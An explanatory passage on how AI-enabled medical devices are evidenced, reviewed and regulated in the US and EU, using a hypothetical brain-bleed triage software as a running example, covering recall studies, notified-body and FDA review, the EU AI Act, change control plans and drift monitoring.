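Public evidence on AI devices already in use is limited. *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* (Windecker et al., 2025) reviewed the FDA's summaries for 903 devices. The summaries reported a clinical performance study for 505 devices and stated that there was none for 218. Of the 505, 41 had a prospective study, 12 had a randomised one, and only 117 had results by age group. Wu and colleagues (*Nature Medicine*, 2021) found no public report of multi-site testing for 93 of 130 devices.

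A study missing from a summary may still exist in the confidential submission, so these figures measure disclosure at least as much as testing. The FDA's draft guidance on AI devices includes an example of a public summary with a "model card", a short standard description of a model and its results (FDA). If companies adopted model cards, hospitals could at least compare products.

Poor disclosure matters more because a model's accuracy often drops when it is used at a new hospital. Zech and colleagues (2018) trained a model to find pneumonia on chest X-rays from two hospital systems. The area under its ROC curve was 0.93 on new X-rays from those two systems and 0.82 on X-rays from a third. Yu, Mohajer and Eng (2022) reviewed 86 published radiology algorithms and found that 81% did worse on outside data, and about a quarter did worse by 0.10 or more. Most of these were research models, not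 certified products.

The Brainomix summary hints at the same effect in a cleared bleed detector. The detector's specificity was 96.6% on one set of 341 scans and 88.1% on another set of 267. At a hospital with 9,500 bleed-free scans a year, those rates would produce about 330 and 1,130 false alarms, respectively. The second set came from a study that also looked for blocked arteries, so its patients may have been harder to assess, but hospitals see such patients too.

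### Recalls

*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, August 2025) checked 950 AI-enabled devices against the FDA's recall database and found 182 recall events for 60 devices. A recall can be anything from a software correction to removal from the market. Diagnostic or measurement errors caused 109 of the events, and 43% of all the events came within a year of clearance, about twice the share for all devices cleared by 510(k). The odds of a recall were 2.8 times as high for devices without reported validation as for devices with it (95% interval 1.6 to 4.7), and 5.9 times as high for devices from publicly traded companies as for other devices.

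Many AI devices are so new that any recall they have had must have been an early one. The study's survival analysis allows for this and still shows that recalls were more common early on. In the first year, 3.4% of devices had a recall, and about 3.1% more had one over the next two years together. This is a reason to expect problems with the bleed software in its first months at new hospitals.

The link between recalls and missing validation is less certain. Lee and colleagues took the validation status from the public summaries, a method with the weakness already mentioned. Large companies also have more devices in use and perhaps better systems for noticing faults, so they would have more recalls even if their products were no worse. A later study, *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Fraser, Caiani and colleagues, 2026), found a weaker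 link. It followed 903 devices, of which 43 had a recall. Devices without information on clinical studies had a recall rate 1.39 times as high as the others, but the interval ran from 0.84 to 3.52, so the data are compatible with no difference. Incorrect use had a stronger association with recalls, at 3.33 times, though that interval also just included 1.

Neither paper shows that a clinical study would have prevented a particular recall. A product with a faulty import can pass a well-designed accuracy test and still need a recall in its second month on the market.

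### Should the evidence match the risk?

A spokesperson for the US health department told Healthcare Brew (2025) that the agency was "not able to confirm" the numbers in the recall analysis but remained committed to safe and effective devices. Regulators and manufacturers argue more broadly that the evidence should be in proportion to the risk. The MDR requires a level of clinical evidence that suits the device and its intended purpose. The FDA accepts stored cases partly because a prospective trial of a rare condition would need an excessive number of patients. COCIR makes a similar argument against clinical investigations for diagnostic software.

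For the bleed software, this reply is largely right. Suppose flagging halves serious harm from delay, from 12 to 6 patients per 10,000 scans. A randomised trial would need about 39,000 scans in each group, or nearly eight years of scans from one hospital, to have an 80% chance of showing this. The model would be obsolete before the trial finished. A trial that measures waiting times needs far fewer patients, because every patient has a waiting time but hardly any suffer serious harm.

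Proportionality is a weak reason to leave out inexpensive evidence, though. Testing stored scans from five hospitals instead of one requires a few more contracts and some months of waiting for data, and publishing the results by scanner and age group costs almost nothing. Stored scans can't show whether radiologists look less carefully at scans the product doesn't flag, so the company has to study that where radiologists use the product. If a second radiologist already rereads a sample of unflagged scans every month, the company could compare them with reread scans from before the installation.

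## Submitting the file and passing review

The maker of the bleed software now has a quality system, a development file, a risk file and test results, which must be reviewed by someone outside the company. In the US, the FDA does this. In Europe, a notified body does it, and the company chooses that body, signs a contract with it and pays its fees.

### Choosing a notified body

EU countries designate each notified body to assess only certain kinds of device, identified by codes. The Commission's public database, NANDO, lists each body's codes. The code for software is MDA 0315, and a body without it cannot certify the bleed software, even if it has long experience certifying hip implants.

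The code does not show how much a notified body knows about trained models. Before applying, the company should ask who would review the model, which imaging products with a trained model the body has certified, and when the review could start. Hogan Lovells' *EU moves to align Notified Bodies’ practices under the MDR and IVDR* describes differences in practice large enough for manufacturers to receive uneven treatment, with smaller manufacturers affected most. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/977* (2026), adopted in May, therefore sets uniform procedures for all notified bodies.

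A notified body may not act as a consultant to the companies it certifies, because it would then be judging its own advice. It may explain what it expects, and the MDCG encourages such "structured dialogue" before and during a review. Explaining and advising are sometimes hard to tell apart. A reviewer can tell the company that software like this looks like class III, but cannot suggest wording that would bring it down to IIb. The company should raise its argument for class IIb during this dialogue, while it can still change its plan for clinical evidence.

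A manufacturer may apply to only one notified body at a time for the same assessment. It must also disclose whether it withdrew an earlier application or another body refused the product, so that it cannot seek a more lenient reviewer while hiding earlier attempts.

The application names the device and its class and includes the quality system documents. At this stage nobody has assessed whether the product works, and notified bodies mostly turn applications away because the device falls outside their codes, documents are missing, or the company has chosen the wrong class.

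If the notified body accepts the application, both sides sign a written agreement. It sets the fees, obliges the company to report incidents and planned changes, and lets the notified body make unannounced visits and suspend or withdraw the certificate.

### The audit and the technical documentation

The notified body then examines the company and the product. The quality-system audit is much like the ISO 13485 audit but also covers the MDR's extra procedures, such as the one for clinical evaluation. In the middle risk classes, the body reviews only a sample of a company's files, but a company with one product will still have its file reviewed.

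The MDR prescribes what the technical documentation contains. A reviewer can find the way through it with a checklist of the general safety and performance requirements in the MDR's Annex I. For each requirement the company states whether it applies, how the product meets it and where the evidence is. Four rows for the bleed software might read:

| Requirement in Annex I | How the product meets it | Evidence |
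|---|---|---|
| 10: Chemical, physical and biological properties | Not applicable; the product is software without physical parts | The reason, in one sentence |
| 17.1: Repeatable, reliable performance | Requirements R-61 to R-64, tested on scans kept out of development | Test report for version 1.0.3 |
| 17.2: Development according to the state of the art | IEC 62304 and IEC 81001-5-1 | Development plan, traceability table, security tests |
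| 17.4: Minimum hardware and network security | Specified server; load test with forty scans | Instructions for use, load test report |

Several people review the file. A software specialist reads the development records, a clinician reads the clinical evaluation, and both check what they read against the device's intended purpose. Many of their questions are about inconsistencies between documents. For example, the instructions may specify adults when the test set includes three sixteen-year-olds, or the test report may name version 1.0.2 when the release record names 1.0.3. The version mismatch could be a typing error, or the company may have tested a different product from the one it wants to sell, so the reviewer has to ask.

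### What reviewers ask about a trained model

Team-NB has published its questionnaire on AI devices, so companies can see most of the questions about the model in advance. The questionnaire is not law, and a reviewer can ask for more. It covers the team's competence, the intended purpose, data, model development, release and monitoring in use. Notified bodies do not regard a model that keeps learning in the hospital as certifiable unless the manufacturer keeps it within validated limits. The bleed model is frozen, so this does not affect it.

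The questions themselves are reasonable. Companies get into trouble with answers that assert something and point to no record.

| What the reviewer wants to know | Answer that brings a second question | Answer that settles it |
|---|---|---|
| Do the scans represent the intended patients? | "The dataset is large and diverse" | A table of scans by hospital, scanner, age, sex and type of bleed, next to the same figures for the hospitals that will buy the product |
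| Could a test patient also be in the training data? | "We split the data at random" | The rule for splitting by patient and hospital, the search for duplicates, the log of every use of the test set |
| Why this model and not a simpler one? | "Deep learning is the state of the art" | The tuning results of the simpler model that the team tried first |
| Which patients does it fail? | "Sensitivity is 95%" | A list of the missed bleeds by size, site and scanner, with a radiologist's comment on each |

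All the answers in the right-hand column take little work if the team kept the records as it went. Otherwise, the first can take weeks to reconstruct, and the second may be impossible to reconstruct, in which case the company needs a new test set.

The notified body sends its questions as a numbered list, and the company answers each one with the changed document and a note of what changed. One answer can affect several documents. For example, if the reviewer doubts the results for patients with metal clips and the company decides to exclude those patients, the exclusion has to appear in the instructions, the intended purpose, the risk file, the clinical evaluation and the import check. If the company leaves it out of the risk file, the reviewer will ask about that in the next round.

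The new regulation on notified bodies pauses the review clock in some cases, such as when a notified body needs input from the European Medicines Agency or an expert panel. NSF advises manufacturers to make their replies "right first time" and to agree on versions, evidence and approvals before answering. This would be good advice even without a time limit, because many notified bodies limit the number of rounds of questions, often to three, and a company that uses them up faces a refusal or has to withdraw its application.

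### Certificate, declaration and CE marking

People who took no part in the assessment then review its findings and decide on certification. They can issue the certificate, refuse it, or attach conditions, such as requiring the company to study within a year how radiologists treat unflagged scans. If refused, the company can appeal through the notified body's procedure or apply to another notified body, which can see the refusal.

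For class IIb the company receives a certificate for its quality system that lists the devices it covers.

The company then issues a declaration of conformity, in which it takes sole responsibility for the product's compliance with the MDR. It remains responsible after certification, for example if the import turns out to drop slices. The company adds the CE marking, followed by the notified body's four-digit number. Because software has no casing, the marking goes on a screen such as "About" and in the instructions. The company also assigns the product its unique device identifier and registers itself and the product in EUDAMED. A manufacturer outside the EU needs an authorised representative inside it, who shares liability for defective devices in some circumstances.

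### The FDA's review

The American procedure ideally starts before the company has finished its tests. In a Pre-Submission, the company describes the product and asks the FDA a few specific questions, such as "Is CuraRad-ICH a suitable predicate?" or "Do 240 bleeds from five hospitals support the claim we propose?" The FDA gives written feedback, and a meeting if the company wants one, at no charge. If the company asks whether its test plan is acceptable in general, it will get a general answer. The feedback does not commit the agency to clearing the product, but a company that departs from it will have to explain why.

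The company submits its 510(k) through eSTAR, an interactive form that asks for different documents depending on the type of device. The FDA has required the form since October 2023. Staff first check whether the submission is complete. If a section is missing or an attachment does not match its title, they put the submission on hold before the scientific review starts.

In the review itself the FDA works through the legal test for substantial equivalence:

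1. Is the predicate legally on the market?
2. Does the new product have the same intended use?
3. If its technology differs, do the differences raise different questions of safety or effectiveness?
4. Do the tests use acceptable methods, and do the results show that the product is as safe and effective as the predicate?

The bleed software can pass the third question even with a quite different kind of trained model, because the reviewer still needs to know how many bleeds it misses, how many false alarms it raises, and how soon the alert arrives. The reviewer can compare these figures with CuraRad-ICH's published results. If the product also drafted the radiology report, it would fail at the second question.

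Most submissions lead to a request for additional information, which FDA staff call an "AI request" (here "AI" stands for "additional information"). The review stops until the company answers, and if it does not answer within 180 days, the agency treats the submission as withdrawn. The letter should explain what is missing and why it matters for the decision. If the company does not understand a request, it can ask for a meeting before spending money on an answer.

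Reviewers' requests about software that reads medical images mainly concern testing, as the FDA's reply to Harrison.ai's petition showed. For the bleed software, a reviewer might ask why only two of the five hospitals are in the US, or who chose the threshold and on which scans. The reviewer is also likely to ask for separate results on thin and thick slices. The company can answer the first two questions from its records. The third request may require rerunning the test, which the company must do without adjusting the model to the test scans.

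The FDA ends the review by deciding whether the product is substantially equivalent to its predicate. If it is, the company can start selling it, subject to the general controls and the special controls for triage software. The FDA does not audit the quality system before it clears a 510(k), which is the largest practical difference from Europe. After a negative decision, the company can submit a new 510(k) with better data, or a De Novo request if no suitable predicate exists.

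A company that applies in both the US and the EU can use the same test reports, risk file and development records. It must add a comparison with a predicate device for the FDA, and a clinical evaluation and the Annex I checklist for the notified body.

### What the AI Act adds for devices

Under the EU AI Act, an AI system is high-risk if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, and a notified body has to assess that device. The bleed software meets both conditions in class IIb or III, and would in IIa too. An AI product in class I is not high-risk under this test because its manufacturer assesses it alone. The Act uses "high-risk" much more broadly than device law does, and the label does not raise a product's class under the MDR.

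The obligations for such devices were to start on 2 August 2027, but Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, an amendment that took effect in July 2026, moved the date to 2 August 2028. The Commission had wanted the obligations to start once the standards and other support were ready. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing, the legislators chose fixed dates instead. Companies therefore know the deadline, but they will have to meet it even if some of the standards are late.

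Systems on the market before 2 August 2028 have to meet these obligations only if their design changes significantly afterwards. If the bleed software goes on sale in 2027, its first version will probably never have to meet them. A later version might, depending on what the company changes.

The MDCG and the AI Board, in which member states coordinate their work on the Act, published joint guidance in June 2025 on how the two laws fit together. This document, MDCG 2025-6, predates the postponement, so its dates are wrong, but its account of the overlap still holds. The main additions to the MDR file are these:

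| Duty | What the MDR file already contains | What the AI Act adds |
|---|---|---|
| Data governance | Test data and results as evidence of performance | Origin, selection and labelling of the training and tuning data too, with a search for bias and gaps |
| Logging | No general duty to record how the product runs | Automatic records of events throughout the system's life |
| Human oversight | Risk controls and usability tests | A design that lets people understand the system's limits, notice misplaced trust, and disregard or override its output |
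| Transparency | Intended purpose, warnings and residual risks in the instructions | Accuracy figures, performance for particular groups where appropriate, and help in interpreting the output and the logs |

A company that has followed good practice for trained models already has most of what the first row lists. It could already use its dataset specifications, labelling instructions and results by scanner and age group to answer the notified body's questions. It may lack a written reason for its choice of data. The Act requires the company to explain what it assumed the scans would show and what it did about patients who were missing from them.

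Logging requires programming. For each scan, the bleed software could record the time of arrival, the model version, the score, the flag and any error. The company and the hospital must each keep the logs under their control for at least six months. If the product runs on the hospital's server, the company may never see the logs unless the contract allows it. The company has good reason to ask for access, because the logs, combined with the time a radiologist opened each scan, would show whether flagged patients wait less. The logs would also contain health data, which the company would have to protect.

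The Act's human oversight requirement covers automation bias, the misplaced trust already listed in the company's risk file. The product must be designed so that users can remain aware of this bias. An instruction to read unflagged scans carefully is a start, but the Act does not specify how a manufacturer shows that awareness affects a radiologist working late in the evening. The company's best evidence would be the monthly rereading of unflagged scans.

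### One assessment for both laws

The notified body checks the AI Act's requirements during the MDR assessment, so medical devices do not go through a second certification procedure. The company may keep one technical file and one quality system, and it signs one declaration and affixes one CE marking for both laws. Serious incidents with medical devices are reported through the MDR's channel, and the Act adds only a duty to report breaches of fundamental rights.

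The notified body gains new powers. It can see the training, tuning and test data where it needs them, and run its own tests if the manufacturer's don't satisfy it. As a last resort, it can demand access to the trained model and its parameters. If it refuses the product because of the training data, the company has to retrain the model before reapplying, whereas under the MDR alone the company could try to strengthen its application with better clinical evidence. A company whose agreements with hospitals don't let reviewers see the scans could be unable to complete the assessment, so it should check those contracts years before 2028.

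### The dispute over double regulation

Industry associations want device law alone to govern AI in devices. MedTech Europe's *Smarter regulation, not deregulation* gives two examples. A company with software that helps pathologists find cancer must already prove the software's clinical validity under the MDR, monitor it after the sale and manage its safety throughout its life. In a glucose monitor with a trained model, the risk to the patient cannot be separated from the device. The association argues that a separate procedure for the AI component would repeat the work without adding a meaningful safety check.

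The AI Act creates no separate procedure for the AI component of a medical device. A company still has to match two sets of definitions and two sets of standards, such as ISO 13485 and EN 18286, and explain to a reviewer why one risk process satisfies both the Act and EU medical device law. This is a real cost for a firm of ten people, but much smaller than the cost of a second certification.

The German association BVMed also asked for at least 24 months to adjust. The legislators granted a one-year postponement, which leaves companies almost exactly two years from the day the amendment took effect.

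Notified bodies answer that the substance of the review would be the same whichever law contained the requirements. They already ask where the data came from, how the labels arose and what users can see. Their own worry is designation, in which a notified body must show the authorities that it is competent to check the AI Act's requirements. If those procedures are slow, there may be too few bodies for AI devices when the obligations begin. Similar shortages followed when the MDR replaced the older device laws, and legislators extended the transitional periods several times, according to the Council of the European Union's *Regulation to simplify rules on medical and in vitro diagnostic devices* (2026).

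If the notified bodies are right about the substance, moving the rules would save manufacturers less than they hope and patients would lose little, but only if device law then includes the AI requirements. Health Action International's *Medical AI at Risk* (2026) argues that nothing would guarantee this, and that AI devices would keep the label "high-risk" but lose any meaningful obligations. The campaign group does not think that "mirroring" the Act in device law would close the gap.

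The disagreement is over whether to move the MDR from Section A to Section B of Annex I of the AI Act, which lists EU product laws. The Act's high-risk requirements apply directly to products under the laws in Section A. For products under Section B, such as cars and aircraft, the EU only has to take those requirements into account when it makes rules under the product law itself. If the MDR were moved, years could pass before the EU made such rules for medical devices. Until then, a reviewer who found the training data unrepresentative would have to rely on the MDR's general requirement for state-of-the-art development. Notified bodies already ask about data under that requirement, but the AI Act's duty to keep logs and the reviewer's explicit right to see the training data and the model would no longer apply.

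### Two bills and one clause

The question of moving devices to Section B came up twice within a year, in two different bills.

The first was the Digital Omnibus on AI, which the Commission presented in November 2025 and which became the amendment of July 2026. The Commission did not propose moving medical devices, but the European Parliament's amendments of 26 March 2026 would have abolished Section A and moved every law in it to Section B, as IPN's *EU “Digital Omnibus on AI”* explains. The Council, which represents the member states, wanted both laws to keep applying to devices in parallel, and according to MedTech Europe its position decided the outcome. Medical devices stayed within the Act's direct reach, while machinery was moved out of it. The Council gave its final approval at the end of June, as EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence*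 (2026) reported.

The second bill is the Commission's December 2025 proposal to revise the MDR, which would also rewrite Rule 11. Its full title, reproduced in the UK Government's *Explanatory Memorandum for COM(2025) 1023*, ends with a change to a list in Annex I of the AI Act. The change would put the MDR in Section B. Medical Device Network describes this as removing devices from the Act's high-risk scope, but devices would keep the high-risk label while the Act's direct obligations would no longer apply to them. The Commission would instead receive powers to set AI requirements under device law.

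In June 2026 the Council reported that several member states supported a single framework for AI devices, and some wanted to add to those powers. National governments were therefore less united behind parallel rules than the outcome of the first bill suggests.

The bill would also change the review procedure. Notified bodies could audit more flexibly and would play a smaller part in assessing lower-risk devices. The bill would create a procedure for settling disputes between them and manufacturers, and would reduce fees for very small companies. The maker of the bleed software would welcome the lower fees, but several governments warned that they could endanger notified bodies that are small businesses themselves. Some also doubted whether the dispute procedure would work as drafted, and others were wary of the combined effect of so many simplifications.

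Parliament's health committee has since approved its version, which largely keeps the Commission's text, according to RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*. The TÜV-Verband, the association of Germany's TÜV testing companies, objected that fewer independent checks and exemptions from the AI Act could create new risks for patients.

On 8 December 2026 the health ministers agreed on the Council's position, based on a compromise by the Irish presidency (Chronicle.lu's *Luxembourg Welcomes Agreement on Medical Device Regulations at EPSCO* (2026)). The same day, the TÜV-Verband criticised this text too in *Medizinprodukte*, saying it meant fewer independent checks and lower safety requirements for AI. If that description is fair, the Council has given up at least part of what it defended in the spring. The association would prefer lighter and cheaper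 reviews for manufacturers with a proven record of quality, and unchanged requirements for everyone else. Its members include notified bodies, which earn fees from these reviews, so it has a financial interest in the outcome, as the manufacturers do.

Parliament's plenary vote was also planned for December. Parliament and the Council then have to agree on one text before anything changes, so for now a company has to plan for 2 August 2028 with the MDR in Section A. For the bleed software, the safest preparation is to write the data documentation and build the logs now, because a notified body will ask about the data under either law, and the company needs the logs to find out whether its product works.

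## Changing the model after certification

Six months after the bleed software goes on sale, its maker will have thousands of new scans and probably a better model, but cannot simply send that model to hospitals. The reviewers saw test results for version 1.0.3 and cleared that version for sale. In the US, a company needs a new 510(k) before it makes a change that could significantly affect the product's safety or effectiveness, or a major change to its intended use. Correcting a spelling mistake on the display doesn't require one. Retraining can alter every parameter in the model, so the company could hardly claim that it doesn't affect which bleeds the software flags.

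A company that can retrain its model every month but needs a review for each update will save up its improvements. Meanwhile, hospitals keep using a model that the company already knows how to improve.

### Locked models and models that keep learning

A locked model gives the same answer to the same scan every time. *AEGIS*, a 2026 paper on monitoring medical AI, states that models on the market are generally locked. A company can still retrain in batches by collecting new scans, training and testing a new model, and releasing it as the next locked version.

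A model that keeps learning in use adjusts its parameters based on the cases it processes. *FDA-Regulated AI-Enabled Medical Devices With Pediatric Indications* warns that such a model could diverge from the version the FDA reviewed. The agency is willing to consider automatic updates if the company sets firm limits on them. They would be a poor idea for the bleed software, because the model would have to learn from radiologists' reports, which the software influences. If the software misses a faint bleed and the radiologist, reassured by the missing flag, overlooks it too, the report will say "no bleed" and the model will learn to repeat the mistake.

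The company also has to choose between giving every hospital the same update and adapting the software to each one. Tuning the threshold separately for 200 hospitals might suit each one better, but the company would then have 200 versions to test and monitor. For the bleed software, it is better to release occasional batched updates to every hospital.

### The American change plan

In December 2022 Congress allowed companies to change a device without a new submission if the change follows a predetermined change control plan that the FDA has approved in advance. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (August 2025) recommends that a plan for an AI device include a description of modifications, a modification protocol and an impact assessment. It replaced a December 2024 version with the same three parts.

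The description of modifications lists the planned changes. The FDA wants only a few, each specific enough to test. The company states how often it will update the product, whether a person or the software makes the updates, and whether every hospital gets the same update. Suitable changes include better accuracy on the same kind of images, compatibility with more scanners, and better performance in a group of patients the product already covers.

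The modification protocol explains how the company will make and test each change. It covers four subjects:

- **Data:** where new scans come from, who labels them and how, and how the company keeps test scans away from the developers.
- **Retraining:** which parts of the model may change, and what triggers a new round, such as a certain number of new scans or a drop in performance.
- **Evaluation:** the measures, the statistical tests and the pass marks, which the company fixes beforehand. The new version has to face both the original version and the latest one.
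- **Update:** how hospitals receive the new version, what the company tells them, how it monitors the result, and when it would go back.

If a new version fails its test, the company records the failure and does not release that version. The company may repeat the test only if it finds a cause unrelated to the plan, such as a faulty test computer.

The impact assessment compares the benefits and risks of each change alone and of all the changes together. Two updates might each add a tolerable number of false alarms but together add too many.

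The user instructions should state that the product uses machine learning and has an approved plan for changes. After each update, they should describe the change, the data supporting it and the current performance. They should leave out changes that the company has not yet released, because a radiologist might think the hospital already has them.

The FDA reviews the plan for changing the model together with the product. Including a plan will bring more questions, but if the FDA and the company cannot settle a problem with it, the company can withdraw the plan and still get the product cleared.

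### Where a plan stops

A planned change has to stay within the product's intended use, and normally within its stated patients and conditions. One of the FDA's hypothetical products resembles the bleed software and flags chest X-rays that seem to show a misplaced feeding tube, so that radiologists read them sooner. Its plan covers retraining for higher sensitivity and adding more X-ray machines. When the manufacturer retrains the model on the same images to find collapsed lungs, it needs a new submission, even though the results are equally good.

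To avoid a new submission, a maker has to follow the planned method as well as make the planned change. In another example, the maker of software for ventilator settings makes a planned change but has to use a different reference standard from the one in its protocol, so it too needs a new submission. The same would apply to the maker of the bleed software if one of its neuroradiologists left and it took the labels from old radiology reports instead.

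If a company departs from its plan without a new submission, its device is generally "adulterated and misbranded", and the FDA can have it seized. Most changes to the plan itself also need a new submission, according to *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025). Plans are optional, and a company may always file a new 510(k) instead.

### How many products have a plan

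Very few AI devices have a predetermined change control plan. Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues (2026), in *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans*, identified 794 AI devices that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025. Only 43 of them, or 5.4%, had a plan, according to Eglovitch (2026), in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*. A review limited to radiology, *Evaluating Transparency of Predetermined Change Control Plans in FDA-Cleared Radiology AI Devices*, found plans for 34 of 870 devices. The FDA cleared 22 of those 34 in 2025. Most of these plans cover retraining on new data, compatibility with more equipment, or optimisation of the algorithm. For nine of the 34 devices, the FDA's database and the product's own summary disagreed, which made the plans difficult to count.

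Dabek and colleagues call the low use a possible missed opportunity and write that the barriers remain unidentified. Part of the reason is that the final guidance only appeared at the end of 2024. Plans also likely see little use because they save review time but not much testing. For every update, the company must still collect and label fresh scans and meet its own criteria. It must also know at the first submission what it will want to change later, which is hard before its product has been used in many hospitals.

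The maker of Fibresolve, which helps to diagnose a lung-scarring disease, updated its model under a plan that the FDA approved with the original product. According to *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System*, the new version had to meet the same sensitivity and specificity targets as the first one, on a locked test set that shared no patients with the training data. It also had to perform no worse than the previous version in subgroups.

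### A change plan for the bleed software

The instructions for the bleed software name scanners from makers A, B and C. Several hospitals are about to buy scanners from maker D, and the import rejects scans from these because nobody has tested the model on them. The company's plan might read:

| Part of the plan | Entry |
|---|---|
| Change | Retrain the model with scans from maker D and add maker D to the compatible scanners; one version for all hospitals, at most twice a year |
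| Training data | At least 2,000 scans from maker D, from three or more hospitals, labelled under the existing instructions |
| What may change | Parameters and threshold; not the layers of the model or the image preparation |
| Test data | 320 scans with bleeds, 80 from each of the four makers, and 600 without; none from a training hospital or an earlier test |
| Sensitivity | Lower end of the 95% interval above 90% overall and above 80% for each maker |
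| Specificity | At most two points below that of version 1.0.3, on the same scans |
| Release | Four weeks unseen alongside the old version at two hospitals; then new instructions and a notice on the screen |
| Roll-back | Return to the previous version if the software misses 12 or more of any 100 consecutive bleeds, counted across all hospitals |

With exact intervals, the new model may miss at most 21 of the 320 bleeds and at most eight of the 80 from any one maker's scanners. A model that truly finds 95% of bleeds on every scanner would pass these sensitivity tests about 88% of the time. One that finds only 85% on maker D's scanners would still pass the test for maker D about 13% of the time. The minimum sensitivity required for each maker is therefore lenient, and a stricter one would require more bleeds in the test set.

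A hospital that sees 500 bleeds a year needs nearly eight months to supply 320 of them. Testing limits the pace of updates far more than training does, and a small company with a few partner hospitals will not manage monthly releases, whether or not it has a plan.

The specificity test needs fewer scans because both versions read the same ones, and only those on which they disagree affect the result. If they disagree on about 3% of scans without bleeding, a test on about 600 bleed-free scans is enough to show a loss of less than two percentage points. A two-point loss would still mean up to 190 more false alarms a year at a hospital with 9,500 bleed-free scans. The company would also have to loosen R-62 to allow it, since the released model already flags the full 6%. Each update is compared with version 1.0.3 because, if each could lose two points against the one before, five updates could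 lose ten.

The roll-back rule needs to respond to a real fall in sensitivity but not to chance variation. A model that still finds 95% of bleeds would trigger a roll-back in about one in 230 blocks of 100 bleeds, while a model that has fallen to 85% would trigger one in about five in six. With 20 hospitals, it takes less than four days to collect 100 bleeds. The previous version has never processed a scan from maker D, so the roll-back must also make the import reject those scans again.

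If a children's hospital now asked for the software, the plan would not cover that use, whatever the test results, because the intended purpose is limited to adults. In the FDA's example of a model that uses data from patients outside the intended population, the change requires a new submission. The company would need a new 510(k) with a test set of children's scans. It would also have to remove one of its risk controls, the check that rejects children's scans.

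### Significant changes in Europe

The MDR does not provide for such a plan. A manufacturer must tell its notified body about planned substantial changes to the quality system or the range of devices, and the notified body assesses them first. For class III devices, the notified body must also approve changes to the product that could affect its safety or performance. The MDR does not define when retraining counts as a substantial change. The MDCG has published guidance on significant changes, MDCG 2020-3, but *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* notes that it covers only devices still on certificates from before the MDR. A company can apply the guidance's criteria to the bleed software, but its notified body does not have to accept them.

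The AI Act requires a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification", which is a change that the company did not plan for in the first assessment and that affects compliance with the Act or alters the intended purpose. Changes that the company decided on in advance and described in its technical documentation do not count, but the Act does not specify how detailed the description must be. The plan for maker D's scanners, with its counts and margins, would be a reasonable attempt at such a description.

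Once the AI Act's duties for devices start in 2028, an update such as adding maker D might need no new assessment under the Act but still need the notified body's approval under the MDR.

The Commission's December 2025 proposal would bring the MDR closer to the American approach. According to Morgan Lewis' *European Commission Issues Proposal to Simplify Medical Devices Regulations* (2025), notified bodies would have to sort changes into those a manufacturer can make without notice, those that need notice but no approval, and those that need prior approval. Where appropriate, the notified body and the manufacturer could also agree on a predetermined change control plan. Borrás reads this as a deliberate attempt to prepare device law for adaptive technologies. MedTech Europe (2026) strongly supports clearer rules on changes.

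The benefit may arrive late even if the proposal becomes law. Baker McKenzie's *The EU's 2025 Proposal to Simplify the Medical and In Vitro Diagnostic* (2025) notes that the new rules are in the annex on notified bodies, which would first have to rewrite their procedures and often their contracts with manufacturers. The firm suggests that manufacturers ask for the looser treatment themselves. The maker of the bleed software could use the plan it wrote for the FDA to do this, since it would need the same data and tests.

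### Drift, and what to log

Even a locked model can perform worse over time if the scans, the patients or the hospital's habits move away from those in the test. For example, a scanner maker's software update might make images sharper. Performance can also drift even if the model still detects bleeds as well as before. If a hospital starts scanning more patients after minor falls, the share of scans with a bleed might drop from 5% to 3%. The share of alarms that are correct would then fall from 45% to 33%, and the radiologists would find the software more annoying without knowing why.

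To tell such cases apart, the company should log, for each scan, the score, the flag, the scanner's maker and software version, the slice thickness, the reason for any rejection, and the diagnosis in the final report.

The diagnosis is the hardest item to get, but for the bleed software it is usually available within hours because a radiologist reads every scan. A typical hospital sees about 42 bleeds a month, and a model with 95% sensitivity misses about two of them. If sensitivity fell to 85%, the model would miss about six, and somebody comparing its flags with the radiologists' reports would notice within a month or two.

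For other products, manufacturers wait much longer to learn whether a prediction was right. If the software predicts strokes over the next five years, they find out after five years, and never for patients who move away. A warning may also lead a doctor to prescribe treatment that prevents the stroke, which makes a correct prediction look like a false alarm.

Without diagnoses to check against, a company can still monitor the software's inputs and outputs. The bleed software should flag about 87 of the 833 scans that arrive in a month, give or take nine. If its specificity dropped from 94% to 90%, the count would rise to about 119, which is a noticeable change. If its sensitivity dropped from 95% to 85%, the count would fall by only four, which is too small a change to distinguish from chance. A monitoring screen that shows only the number of flags will therefore reveal a rise in false alarms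 but not a rise in missed bleeds, which is more dangerous for patients.

The monthly rereading of unflagged scans is meant to find bleeds missing from the reports, but a single hospital cannot reread enough scans to see a trend. If the software and the radiologist together miss 2.5 bleeds a year, and a second radiologist rereads 100 of the unflagged scans each month, the hospital will find about one missed bleed every three years. Two hundred hospitals doing the same would find about 67 a year, so only the company could see a trend, by pooling their results.

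### Reporting incidents and withdrawing the product

Under the MDR, a manufacturer has to report a serious incident within 15 days of learning of it, or within 10 days if a patient has died. According to Borrás, the December 2025 proposal would extend the 15 days to 30, already the usual limit in the US. If the software fails to flag a bleed and the delay seriously harms the patient, the company has to consider a report even though the model was working as specified. The MDR exempts expected side effects that the manufacturer has documented and quantified. A company might argue that a known miss rate is one, but it would be unwise to rely on that argument after a death.

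Drift seldom produces a single reportable event. *AEGIS* argues that the FDA's adverse event database cannot capture gradual decline for this reason. The MDR goes a little further by also requiring manufacturers to report a statistically significant rise in less serious incidents if it could affect the balance of benefit and risk. But the manufacturer has to notice the rise first, which is harder because radiologists do not file a complaint about every false alarm.

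The proposal would also require manufacturers to write periodic safety reports less often. These reports are currently due at least once a year for class IIb devices. Together with change plans, this would let manufacturers change a model faster while reporting on it less often, which is acceptable only if the plans include monitoring and a roll-back rule.

If an update causes the problem, the company can return to the previous version, provided it has kept that version ready to install. If no safe version exists, it has to switch the flagging off. The worklist then returns to the order it had before flagging, which is tolerable as long as the hospital knows about the change. Otherwise, radiologists may assume that a list without flags contains no bleeds. The company therefore has to notify every hospital at once, both by letter and on the worklist itself, and inform the authorities.

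### How well companies monitor their models

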